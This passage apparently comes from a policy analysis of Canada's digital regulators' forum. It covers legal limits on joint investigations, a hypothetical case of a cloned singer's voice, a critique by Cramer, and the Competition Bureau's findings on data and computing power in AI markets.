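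The law also limits what the members can do together. In the same testimony on openparliament.ca, Dufresne said that the forum's members could not collaborate on investigations, although the OPC could do so with the US Federal Trade Commission. In the case of the cloned singer, the anti-spam law would let three members share information about the text message. A joint paper can help officials spot such a case sooner, but they would still have to investigate the wider privacy and marketing questions separately.

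Cramer's alternative also has a drawback. A forum that studied only companies' business models might never ask who the author of an AI-generated song is, or whether a deepfake counts as personal information, since the person who cloned the singer may have no connection to a large platform.

The DRCF explains that platforms have duties under consumer law when they publish misleading synthetic content, even if they sell nothing to consumers themselves. The four summaries in the Canadian release do not discuss platforms' duties to their users.

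The Competition Bureau's own work has come closer to what Cramer wants. In a report on its consultation about AI and competition, which Singh describes, the Bureau noted that large companies' control of data can keep new firms out of AI markets, and that major technology firms often control the computing power, data centres and specialized chips that AI developers need. The Competition Bureau (2024) had named the forum in its discussion paper for that consultation. A joint study could have added the OPC's view of what the same control over data means for privacy, which would have answered Cramer better than four separate views of synthetic media.
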